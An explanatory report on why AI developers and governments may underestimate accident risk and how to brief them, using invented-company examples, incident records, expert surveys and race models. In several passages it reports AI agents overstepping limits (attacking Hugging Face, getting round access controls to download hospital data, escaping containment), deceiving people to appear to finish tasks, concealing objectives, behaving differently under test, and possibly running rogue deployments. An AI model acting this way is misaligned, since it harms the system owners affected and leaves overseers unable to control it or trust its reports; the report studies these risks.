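# Why AI developers and governments underestimate accident risk, and how to communicate it to them

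## AI accidents and what it means to underestimate them

An AI accident is serious harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that neither its developer nor its user intended. Concern about large accidents centres on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It extends to governments, which regulate these companies, buy from them and mostly want their own country's companies to stay ahead. Critics say that both groups underestimate the risk. This can mean several things, and anyone trying to change a chief executive's or a minister's mind needs to know which is true.

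### Accidents, misuse and structure

People usually sort AI harms by intent. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do something unethical, such as faking a video of a politician or automating fraud. In an accident, the system behaves in a way that nobody wanted. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, an AI agent (a system that takes actions itself, such as running code or sending messages) may read a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and then act against its user. This is misuse because the attacker intended it, even though the developer and user did not.

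Most AI failures are small. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists a chatbot that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. A customer who relies on that answer loses some money, which is hardly serious harm. The same kind of failure in a system that gives health advice can injure someone. In one study the report cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

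Catastrophic risk, at the other end, is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was extrapolating from an attack that OpenAI's agents made in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe the attack in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before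 Cyberattacks*. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some find it implausible. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not cause it.

Sorting AI harms by intent, as accidents or misuse, leaves out what Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call structural harms, which occur when technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. They point out that both "accident" and "misuse" direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that went wrong or the person who abused it. Their example of a structural harm is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but contested account of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general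 war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody abused them. An AI counterpart would be software that tracks nuclear submarines so well that a state fears losing its ability to retaliate and strikes early in a crisis.

Structural pressures, such as competition, also cause accidents. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers were afraid that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

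Calling a harm an "accident" means only that nobody wanted it. Somebody may still have been careless or knowingly taken a risk. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a reply to the essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, noting that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

### Three situations that pass for underestimation

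A risk estimate is an actor's belief about how likely and how bad an accident is. Risk tolerance is how much estimated risk the actor will accept in exchange for a benefit. An externality is the part of an accident's harm that falls on people other than those who took the risk. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers the people in the car as well as pedestrians and other drivers, who bought nothing from Volkswagen.

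An invented company helps to keep these apart. Merrow has built an agent that schedules repairs on electricity grids, and can release it today or spend three more months testing it. Suppose that releasing today earns Merrow 400 million dollars more than waiting would. Suppose also that the best evidence puts the chance of a serious accident at 5%, that the accident would do 20 billion dollars of damage, and that the extra testing would remove the danger. A company that goes by expected costs releases early when

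*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the benefit of releasing now, *p* the probability it assigns to the accident and *L* the loss it counts. With all the damage included, *p* × *L* is one billion dollars, well above 400 million. Merrow releases anyway.

Merrow may also be acting in good faith on an estimate that is too low. If its engineers put the chance of an accident at 1%, the expected damage is only 200 million dollars, and even a company that counted all the harm to everyone would release early. Askell and colleagues note that the inner workings of neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures hard to predict, so a company can be over-confident about its own product and spend too little on precautions. In this case, the right approach is to show the engineers evidence about the system, such as a failed test or an incident with a similar agent elsewhere. Once they believe the chance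 is above 2%, the expected damage they calculate will outweigh the gain from early release.

Now suppose everyone at Merrow believes the 5%, but the company is worth only 2 billion dollars and cannot pay out more than that. Its own expected loss is 100 million dollars. The other 18 billion dollars of damage would fall on households, hospitals and other electricity users. A better briefing about the danger would achieve very little, because waiting would be cheaper for Merrow only if the chance were above 20%. Askell and colleagues warn of this effect for catastrophic failures in general, since a company cannot lose more than it is able to pay.

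Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, in which what is most profitable for a company differs from what is best for society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as many harms from AI are. Liability law could make companies bear some of the cost of these harms, but it is unclear how courts will divide responsibility among the firm that trained the model, the firm that built a product on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user.

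The message about an externality should therefore be aimed mainly at people who can change who pays. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, Bengio asked for compulsory liability insurance and for licences of the kind that aviation and nuclear energy require. Licensing matters more for larger accidents because, as Askell and colleagues observe, some losses would be too great for any company or insurer to cover. Merrow's directors may still listen to an argument about the damage they would suffer themselves, starting with the end of the company.

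Merrow might also release the agent without underestimating the risk. Suppose its board accepts the 5%, counts the full 20 billion dollars, and estimates that the agent will spare the public 800 million dollars' worth of blackouts over the three months. With the 400 million added, the benefit is 1.2 billion dollars, more than the expected damage of 1 billion. The board would be taking the risk knowingly, and it might be right to do so. Telling these directors that accidents are dangerous would insult them. It would be more useful to ask whether the 800 million is a sound figure, whether a release to a few grids would secure most of it, and what authority Merrow has to accept a risk on behalf of people it has never asked.

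That last question has no settled answer in the real industry. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Companies often set their risk tolerance implicitly, through policy and habit. Some describe it in terms of marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. This lets the permitted level of risk rise as rivals release riskier products. Executives sometimes state their tolerance publicly. Linford (2026) reports in *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for broad access to AI. Altman was describing what he thinks that benefit is worth. He gave no probability, and "some bad things" need not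 include catastrophes.

Real organisations seldom fit just one description. Uber's engineers knew that the brake was off. The danger fell partly on people outside the car, and the engineers presumably also thought a fatal crash was unlikely.

### Competitive pressure

Much of Merrow's 400 million dollars might depend on reaching customers before a competitor does. Competitive pressure is the expected loss of money, position or security from moving more slowly than a rival. It raises the benefit of moving quickly, so the more a company expects to lose from a delay, the more risk it will take to avoid one, even if it estimates that risk perfectly.

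Askell and colleagues describe how cuts to safety spending spread. One company cuts its spending to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut too, to regain their places. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but all their systems are more dangerous. Each would have preferred the outcome in which they all kept up their safety spending. The Harris School of Public Policy's *Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe* reports a formal result in the same direction.

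The argument holds only if being first brings a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants to a market often do better. They also have to explain why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race each other to sell untested medicines. They answer that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. AI developers have so far faced much less of this pressure.

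Bengio and colleagues describe the same tradeoff between speed and safety in the current AI industry. A developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Governments face a similar choice, because many now consider AI economically and strategically important, and safety measures that slow domestic firms are harder to justify if other countries seem to have none. States also have no authority above them to set a common rule. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

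Executives themselves talk this way. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes the risks more acute. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists obstacles to acting on the agreement, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and a White House unwilling to lose its edge over China.

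Bengio told the Security Council not to accept the AI race as an excuse. "The race is not a law of nature", he said, and companies that claim they would slow down if they could are able to. He is right that nothing physically prevents a company from waiting, but Askell and colleagues explain why each company expects to lose by it. An outsider has to change that expectation.

### Who decides, and what they can change

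The right message is wasted on a person who cannot act on it. In broad terms, powers are divided like this:

| Who | What they can change | Where their power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Release dates, time for testing, safety budgets, outsiders' access to models | Rivals' conduct |
| Company boards | The chief executive, the company's risk tolerance, what managers must report | Problems that managers do not bring to them |
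| Company safety staff | The tests, the written findings, the advice to release or wait | Usually, the final decision |
| Ministers | Government policy, agencies' priorities, talks with other countries | New law, without the legislature |
| Legislators | Liability, licensing, compulsory testing, protection for whistleblowers | Anything that has to happen this month |
| Staff of ministers and legislators | Draft text, the choice of witnesses, which briefings their principal reads | The vote or the signature |
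| Security officials | Threat assessments, pressure to restrict a dangerous model | Who pays for ordinary accidents |

The gap between executives and legislators showed in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on choices by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and set out principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a law that binds every company. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The difference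 between the two waits suggests how much longer a chief executive may be willing to wait when rivals have to wait too.

Bengio and colleagues note, however, that major laws typically take years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Security officials can act faster. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, and that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities.

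Safety staff who lose an argument inside their company can leave and make it in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, did so in September 2026. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for a slower pace a few days later, though Berkowitz cautions that this was not necessarily a direct response.

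Anyone briefing an AI developer or government official on accident risk should first check whether that person underestimates it. People can also release a dangerous system because the harm would fall on others, or because they knowingly accept the risk. If the person's estimate is too low, the next step is to find out why. The cause may be competition, how a company treats warnings from its own staff, or how a government gets its information, and it determines which evidence is worth presenting. The briefer can then prepare an explanation suited to the listener, along with probabilities and their uncertainty, before giving the briefing and later checking what the listener did differently. At every stage, the briefer has to watch for warnings that make matters worse, either by speeding up a race or by making the audience tired of hearing them.

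## Testing whether a developer or government underestimates the risk

A company or government underestimates a risk if its own estimate is lower than a better one. The first step in testing for this is to record what it has said about the risk and compare that with an independent estimate. If the two differ, the next question is whether the gap explains the decision to go ahead, or whether the people in charge would make the same decision even if they accepted the independent estimate.

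The simplest test is to ask them what chance of an accident would make them wait. Suppose the directors of Merrow, the invented company with an agent for electricity grids, believe the chance is 1% when the best evidence puts it at 5%. If they would wait at anything above 2%, showing them the evidence should change the decision. If they would wait only above 20%, because they count only what Merrow itself can lose, the obstacle is how much risk they tolerate, and proving that the chance is 5% will not change the decision. The question should come before the evidence, because someone who has just seen an unwelcome estimate may pick a threshold above it.

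Both numbers must also describe the same event, system and period. For example, a chief executive's guess about the chance of human extinction this century cannot show whether the company has correctly estimated the risk from next month's release.

### Where developers and governments state their estimates

Developers release new models with safety reports, often called system cards, that describe how the models behaved in tests. They also publish frameworks that set out how they will manage severe risks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

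Few of these documents contain a probability that an outsider could check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* classes a harm as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses in a single incident. OpenAI estimates how likely and how bad such harms are for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But it sorts models into tiers by what they can do, without giving probabilities, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't give a figure for how much risk is acceptable.

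It is hard to hold anyone to wording like this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had reached the "critical" level in the company's risk policy, and OpenAI did not answer directly. One expert thought that they had, on a plain reading of the definition, but it requires a model to find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute.

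The one promise in the framework that a director or regulator can use is OpenAI's promise to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Anyone with the authority to see that document should ask for it, since it is the closest thing to a stated estimate of the risk.

Governments publish less. Britain's *National Risk Register* (2023) scores sudden emergencies, such as floods and power failures, for likelihood and impact, but it lists AI among the chronic risks, long-term problems that it does not score. Where no official number exists, one cannot be worked out from what a government does, such as how little it spends on oversight. A minister may spend little because they think the danger is small, or because they think it is large but that falling behind another country would be worse.

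### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for its first public sale of shares. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and had already failed to stop some attempts to get around them, so the condition about safeguards offers much less reassurance.

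*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports two further admissions: that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended as they get better at concealing their objectives. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that the company expects its success to depend largely on having the best models and warns that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Four of its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, though Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond the task.

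Investors bought the shares anyway, despite fears of an AI bubble and public anxiety about the technology, as Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the close of the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

None of these warnings includes a probability, but Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That is well above the 5% that the typical AI researcher gave in 2023. By this measure, Amodei does not underestimate catastrophic risk, and a briefing meant to convince him that the danger exists would be unnecessary. Anthropic may be going ahead because it accepts the risk for the sake of the benefits, or because it believes that less careful companies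 would build the same systems if it stopped. However, Amodei's estimate covers AI in general, so he could still underestimate the risk from the next model.

Prospectuses are also an odd place to look for an honest estimate of risk. The State of AI, a newsletter, points out that a company is legally accountable for the risks it describes there to prospective investors. This makes the text more serious than an interview, but it also gives lawyers a reason to include every danger, however remote. An entry therefore shows only that someone thought it was unsafe to leave out. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the section contains little about the risks to everybody else. Prospectuses cover harm to outsiders only when it could also hurt shareholders,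 for example through a lawsuit or a lost customer.

A developer's share price is a poor measure of how risky investors think its work is, because the price can be high even when they see a substantial chance of catastrophe. Suppose an investor thinks the company would be worth $2 trillion without a catastrophe, and believes there is a 10% chance of one that wipes out everything. The investor should still be willing to pay up to $1.8 trillion for the company.

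### Incident counts

Counting past incidents is a way to assess risk without asking for anyone's opinion. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harms and near harms from AI in use, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to RockCyber, a security publication. The 55% rise is hard to interpret because the database includes damage to reputations and rights as well as safety failures, many incidents are missing from it, and people used AI far more in 2025. If use grew by more than 55%, recorded incidents per use fell.

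The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. An AI system writes the summaries for entries such as *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). The entries are useful for finding cases but contain too little detail to judge them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, keeps a narrower list. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR chose 18 of them as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count may be higher than OpenAI's only because Anthropic wrote more down, and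 a ranking by incident count would punish it for that.

METR adds that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to report or never caught. OpenAI's record shows why this caveat matters. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026, including one in which a model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The four cases added that week all dated from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. If asked in early July how often its agents overstepped, the company would have sincerely given too low an answer. This is among the best evidence that a frontier developer has underestimated the danger from its own systems, and it does not depend on assuming bad faith.

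The total of 19 cannot show whether misbehaviour is increasing. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the six reports of mid-September as the first under a new disclosure framework, so part of the growth since then reflects a decision to publish. Before that, OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

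Rates would be easier to compare than counts, because a list of 44 cases does not show how many times agents did similar work without overstepping. Even a reliable rate of cheating in tests would not measure how often serious accidents happen, since most cheating in tests harms nobody.

METR also tried to judge the danger as a whole in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down, though it expected this to become more feasible within months. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of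 harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

This is a better basis for comparison than any count, because METR saw things that the public cannot. METR lists the limits on its independence. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, companies could remove details, and METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Most of these limits would tend to make the industry look better, so a developer whose own assessment is more favorable than METR's should explain why.

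Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reports leave out information investigators need to find a cause, such as the prompts users gave the agent. METR goes further, proposing that companies log incidents systematically and let outside researchers run the models involved, read the transcripts and interview staff (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

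### Expert surveys and forecasts

Expert opinion is the usual yardstick for the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject, questioning 2,778 of them in 2023. One question, summarised in Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Quoting either figure alone is misleading, because half the respondents put the risk at 5% or less, while a minority gave very large numbers that raised the mean.

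Small changes in wording also mattered. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, although this is only one way the broader event could happen and so cannot be more likely. Researchers with settled views would probably have answered more consistently. The respondents are also experts in building AI, which is a different skill from predicting its effects on the world. Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers' choice of career may lead them to give lower estimates, while their appreciation of the technical difficulties may lead them to give higher ones.

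A newer survey is also a poor benchmark. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares had co-written. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median beforehand was already about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. A briefer would be wrong to cite this figure as expert opinion, because these people had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction and they answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

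A developer's or government's estimate of the risk can also be compared with the estimates of forecasters who have a good record. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that brought AI specialists together with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate about short-term events. The median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Accuracy over a year or two may not carry over to a century, and forecasters have been badly wrong about how fast AI would improve. Kestin and Soares point out that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

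These yardsticks differ by a factor of ten or more, so they can't show that a developer who puts extinction risk at 2% is underestimating it. But they are grounds for expecting anyone who treats the risk as zero to explain why, because very few people who have studied the matter are that sure.

### What a clean safety record can show

Developers often base their risk estimates on tests in which no serious accident happened. Suppose Merrow's agent schedules repairs on simulated grids 1,000 times without a serious accident. How dangerous could the agent still be?

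If each run has the same chance *p* of a serious accident, and the runs are independent, the chance of 1,000 runs without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on *p*, which is very nearly 3 in 1,000. More generally, after *n* runs without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 3 accidents per 1,000 runs, a million runs in real use would produce about 3,000 accidents.

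This is an upper limit, so a briefing should not present it as a prediction. The true rate may be zero, or it may be 1 in 10,000, and the test can hardly distinguish the two. At 1 in 10,000, Merrow would have had about a 90% chance of a clean test, and it should expect 100 accidents in its first million runs.

Merrow's engineers put the chance of any serious accident after release at 1%. If the agent will make a million runs in that time, their estimate implies a rate of about 1 in 100 million per run. To support that by testing alone, they would need some 300 million clean runs, and they have 1,000. Almost all of their confidence must therefore come from somewhere else. They may have a good reason for it, such as a physical interlock that prevents the agent from disconnecting a hospital, or the record of similar software. They may also simply feel that the product is good. Asking them where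 their confidence comes from will usually reveal more than another round of tests.

The rule itself fails when its assumptions do, and mostly in the dangerous direction:

- **The runs are not independent.** If Merrow ran 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the agent always behaves alike in the same scenario, it has really done 20 tests. The upper limit is then about 14%.
- **The system changes.** An updated model or a new tool makes it a different agent, and the old runs count for less. METR's conclusions apply to the agents of February and March 2026 for this reason.
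- **Real use differs from the test.** Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.
- **Some accidents go unnoticed.** If Merrow would detect only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 1,000. OpenAI's late discoveries show that this happens.

### The case that the risk is overestimated

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. An AI system would have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone gave it power over something important, and dangerous faults would tend to show up during those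 tasks. They also think that markets and regulators punish carelessness more than talk of an AI race suggests. In self-driving cars, developers with poor safety records have fallen behind more careful ones. Uber, whose car killed a pedestrian in 2018, sold its self-driving unit two years later.

Narayanan and Kapoor know the opposing evidence well, since Narayanan advised on Bengio's report and Kapoor helped to write it. They have also argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because no past cases are similar enough to base an estimate on. If they are right, their argument equally weakens claims that developers underestimate this risk and claims that activists exaggerate it.

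Some findings from 2026 support them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The cases OpenAI published look more like reckless shortcuts than bids for control. Companies can also gain from alarming claims. The State of AI argues that warnings about extinction have helped market Anthropic as the careful laboratory.

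Other evidence from the year counts against the idea that trust will come slowly. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a "large and growing share" of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. Developers have already handed AI important work where an undetected fault could pass into the next model. Several of the 2026 incidents also happened during testing, before anyone had given the agents real work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument remains strong for hospitals and banks but is much weaker for frontier developers.

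A fair test must be able to find that a developer's estimate is too high, because overestimating the risk also does harm. A three-month delay at Merrow would cause blackouts costing the public $800 million, and Bengio and colleagues warn that governments which act too early can entrench measures that do not work.

Anyone testing for underestimation also has to judge an old estimate by what people could have known when they made it, which means asking whether the evidence was available then and whether anyone looked for it. Bengio and colleagues judged the systems of 2025 incapable of causing loss of control, and what later agents did in July 2026 does not by itself show that this judgement was complacent. OpenAI's agents left traces in June that the company did not find until August or September, so it is reasonable to criticise how the company searched for evidence.

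The outcome of a single release is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose an outsider thinks Merrow's 1% and the rival figure of 5% are equally likely to be right. If the release ends in a serious accident, the outsider should become about 83% confident in the 5% figure. If nothing goes wrong, their confidence in the 1% figure should rise only from 50% to 51%, though Merrow's directors will probably feel that the months without an accident have proved them right.

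## How competition makes a known risk look acceptable

Competitive pressure can lead a company to release a system it knows is dangerous. A simple game shows the level of risk at which this happens and what would change the company's decision.

### A race between two companies

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, are competing for a winner-take-all market worth $100 million. If both work at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one rushes while the other is careful, the one that rushes has a 90% chance. Each company that rushes also adds a probability *p* of an accident, which would cost each company $200 million no matter who caused it.

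Suppose that *p* is 10%. Alder can then expect these results, in millions of dollars:

| | Birch is careful | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | 50 | −10 |
| Alder rushes | 70 | 10 |

Alder does better by rushing whether or not Birch rushes, and the same is true of Birch. So both rush, and each expects 10 million dollars instead of the 50 million it would expect if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies could agree to be careful, but either one could then gain another 20 million by breaking the agreement.

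Rushing raises a company's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, either from 50% to 90% or from 10% to 50%. That is worth 40 million dollars. It also adds 200 × *p* million to the company's expected losses, so it pays as long as

200 × *p* < 40, or *p* < 20%

A briefing that raised both companies' estimates from 1% to 10% would therefore not stop them from rushing, even though each would expect to make 10 million dollars instead of 46 million. To make them careful, the briefing would have to raise their estimates above 20%, or somebody would have to change the payoffs. If an accident cost each company 500 million dollars, the threshold would fall to 8%, and a 10% risk would be enough to make both careful. Reducing the advantage of speed would also lower the threshold. If rushing alone gave a 65% chance of winning instead of 90%, it would be 7.5%.

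When *p* is between 12.5% and 20%, both companies rush even though each expects to lose money. At 15%, each expects to lose 10 million dollars. Alder would expect to lose 20 million dollars if it became careful while Birch kept rushing, because an accident at Birch would still hurt Alder.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same thing in a fuller model, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the number of firms in a market passes a threshold, they all race, even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could be why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions to build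 the technology. It is also a reason to be wary of telling them the race is a bad bet, since they may already agree.

### The least worried company sets the pace

Alder and Birch would both be careful if they knew the risk was above 20%. Suppose the true risk is 25%, and companies' estimates scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single company then has a 31% chance of putting the risk below 20% and rushing. The chance that at least one company rushes rises to 52% with two companies and about 97% with ten, if they all have the same threshold, because nobody rushes only when every company puts the risk above 20%.

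In this example, the company that goes ahead is the one that underestimates the risk most, and none of the companies is unusually greedy or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They show that it affects even people who want only the common good. If each of them can act alone and follows their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best for everyone.

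For a briefer, the lowest risk estimate in an industry matters more than the average one. Persuading nine companies out of ten may achieve little if the tenth is the one that was going to rush. The briefer can usefully ask the tenth company why its estimate is lower than the others', since it may have a good reason, such as a better safeguard, or none.

Companies could also pool their estimates. The average of ten independent estimates would have a standard deviation of only about 3 points and about a 6% chance of falling below 20%. Real estimates are less independent, because AI companies run similar tests and hire each other's staff. If all ten companies made the same mistake, averaging would not correct it, and they would all rush.

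The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their remedy for the curse, a principle that would discourage people from acting alone. Differences of opinion also help good ideas survive. If a product is safe but most companies wrongly fear it, one optimistic company is enough to bring it to market. However, delaying a safe product does less damage than an irreversible catastrophe, so the argument for checking with others is strongest where the possible harm is greatest.

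The company that most wants to win can also determine how much risk the others take. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in the competition, but the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions that anyone chooses. A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone, all players choose the same restrictions, and the player that values winning most determines how strict these can be. This happens even if every player fears a catastrophe far more than it wants the prize, provided that a small technical advantage is likely to decide the winner.

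### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, cited by most later ones, in which teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. This AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

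When two teams can each have any capability from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Neither team gains by cutting its safety slightly from that level, because the better chance of winning is cancelled out by the added danger in the half of cases it would have won anyway.

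If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67%. The stronger team has to reduce its safety level until it is no higher than its lead, because otherwise the weaker team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. A team that leads by 0.1 can have a safety level of at most 0.1, and the average lead is one third. Halving the enmity between the teams lowers the risk to 42% when capabilities are public and to zero when nobody knows them.

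Armstrong and colleagues thought that developers in 2013 were almost completely ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers today compare their AI systems with their rivals' on public benchmarks. In the paper's model, telling a board that its rival is close behind is dangerous, even if it is true, and talk of a race can be dangerous too.

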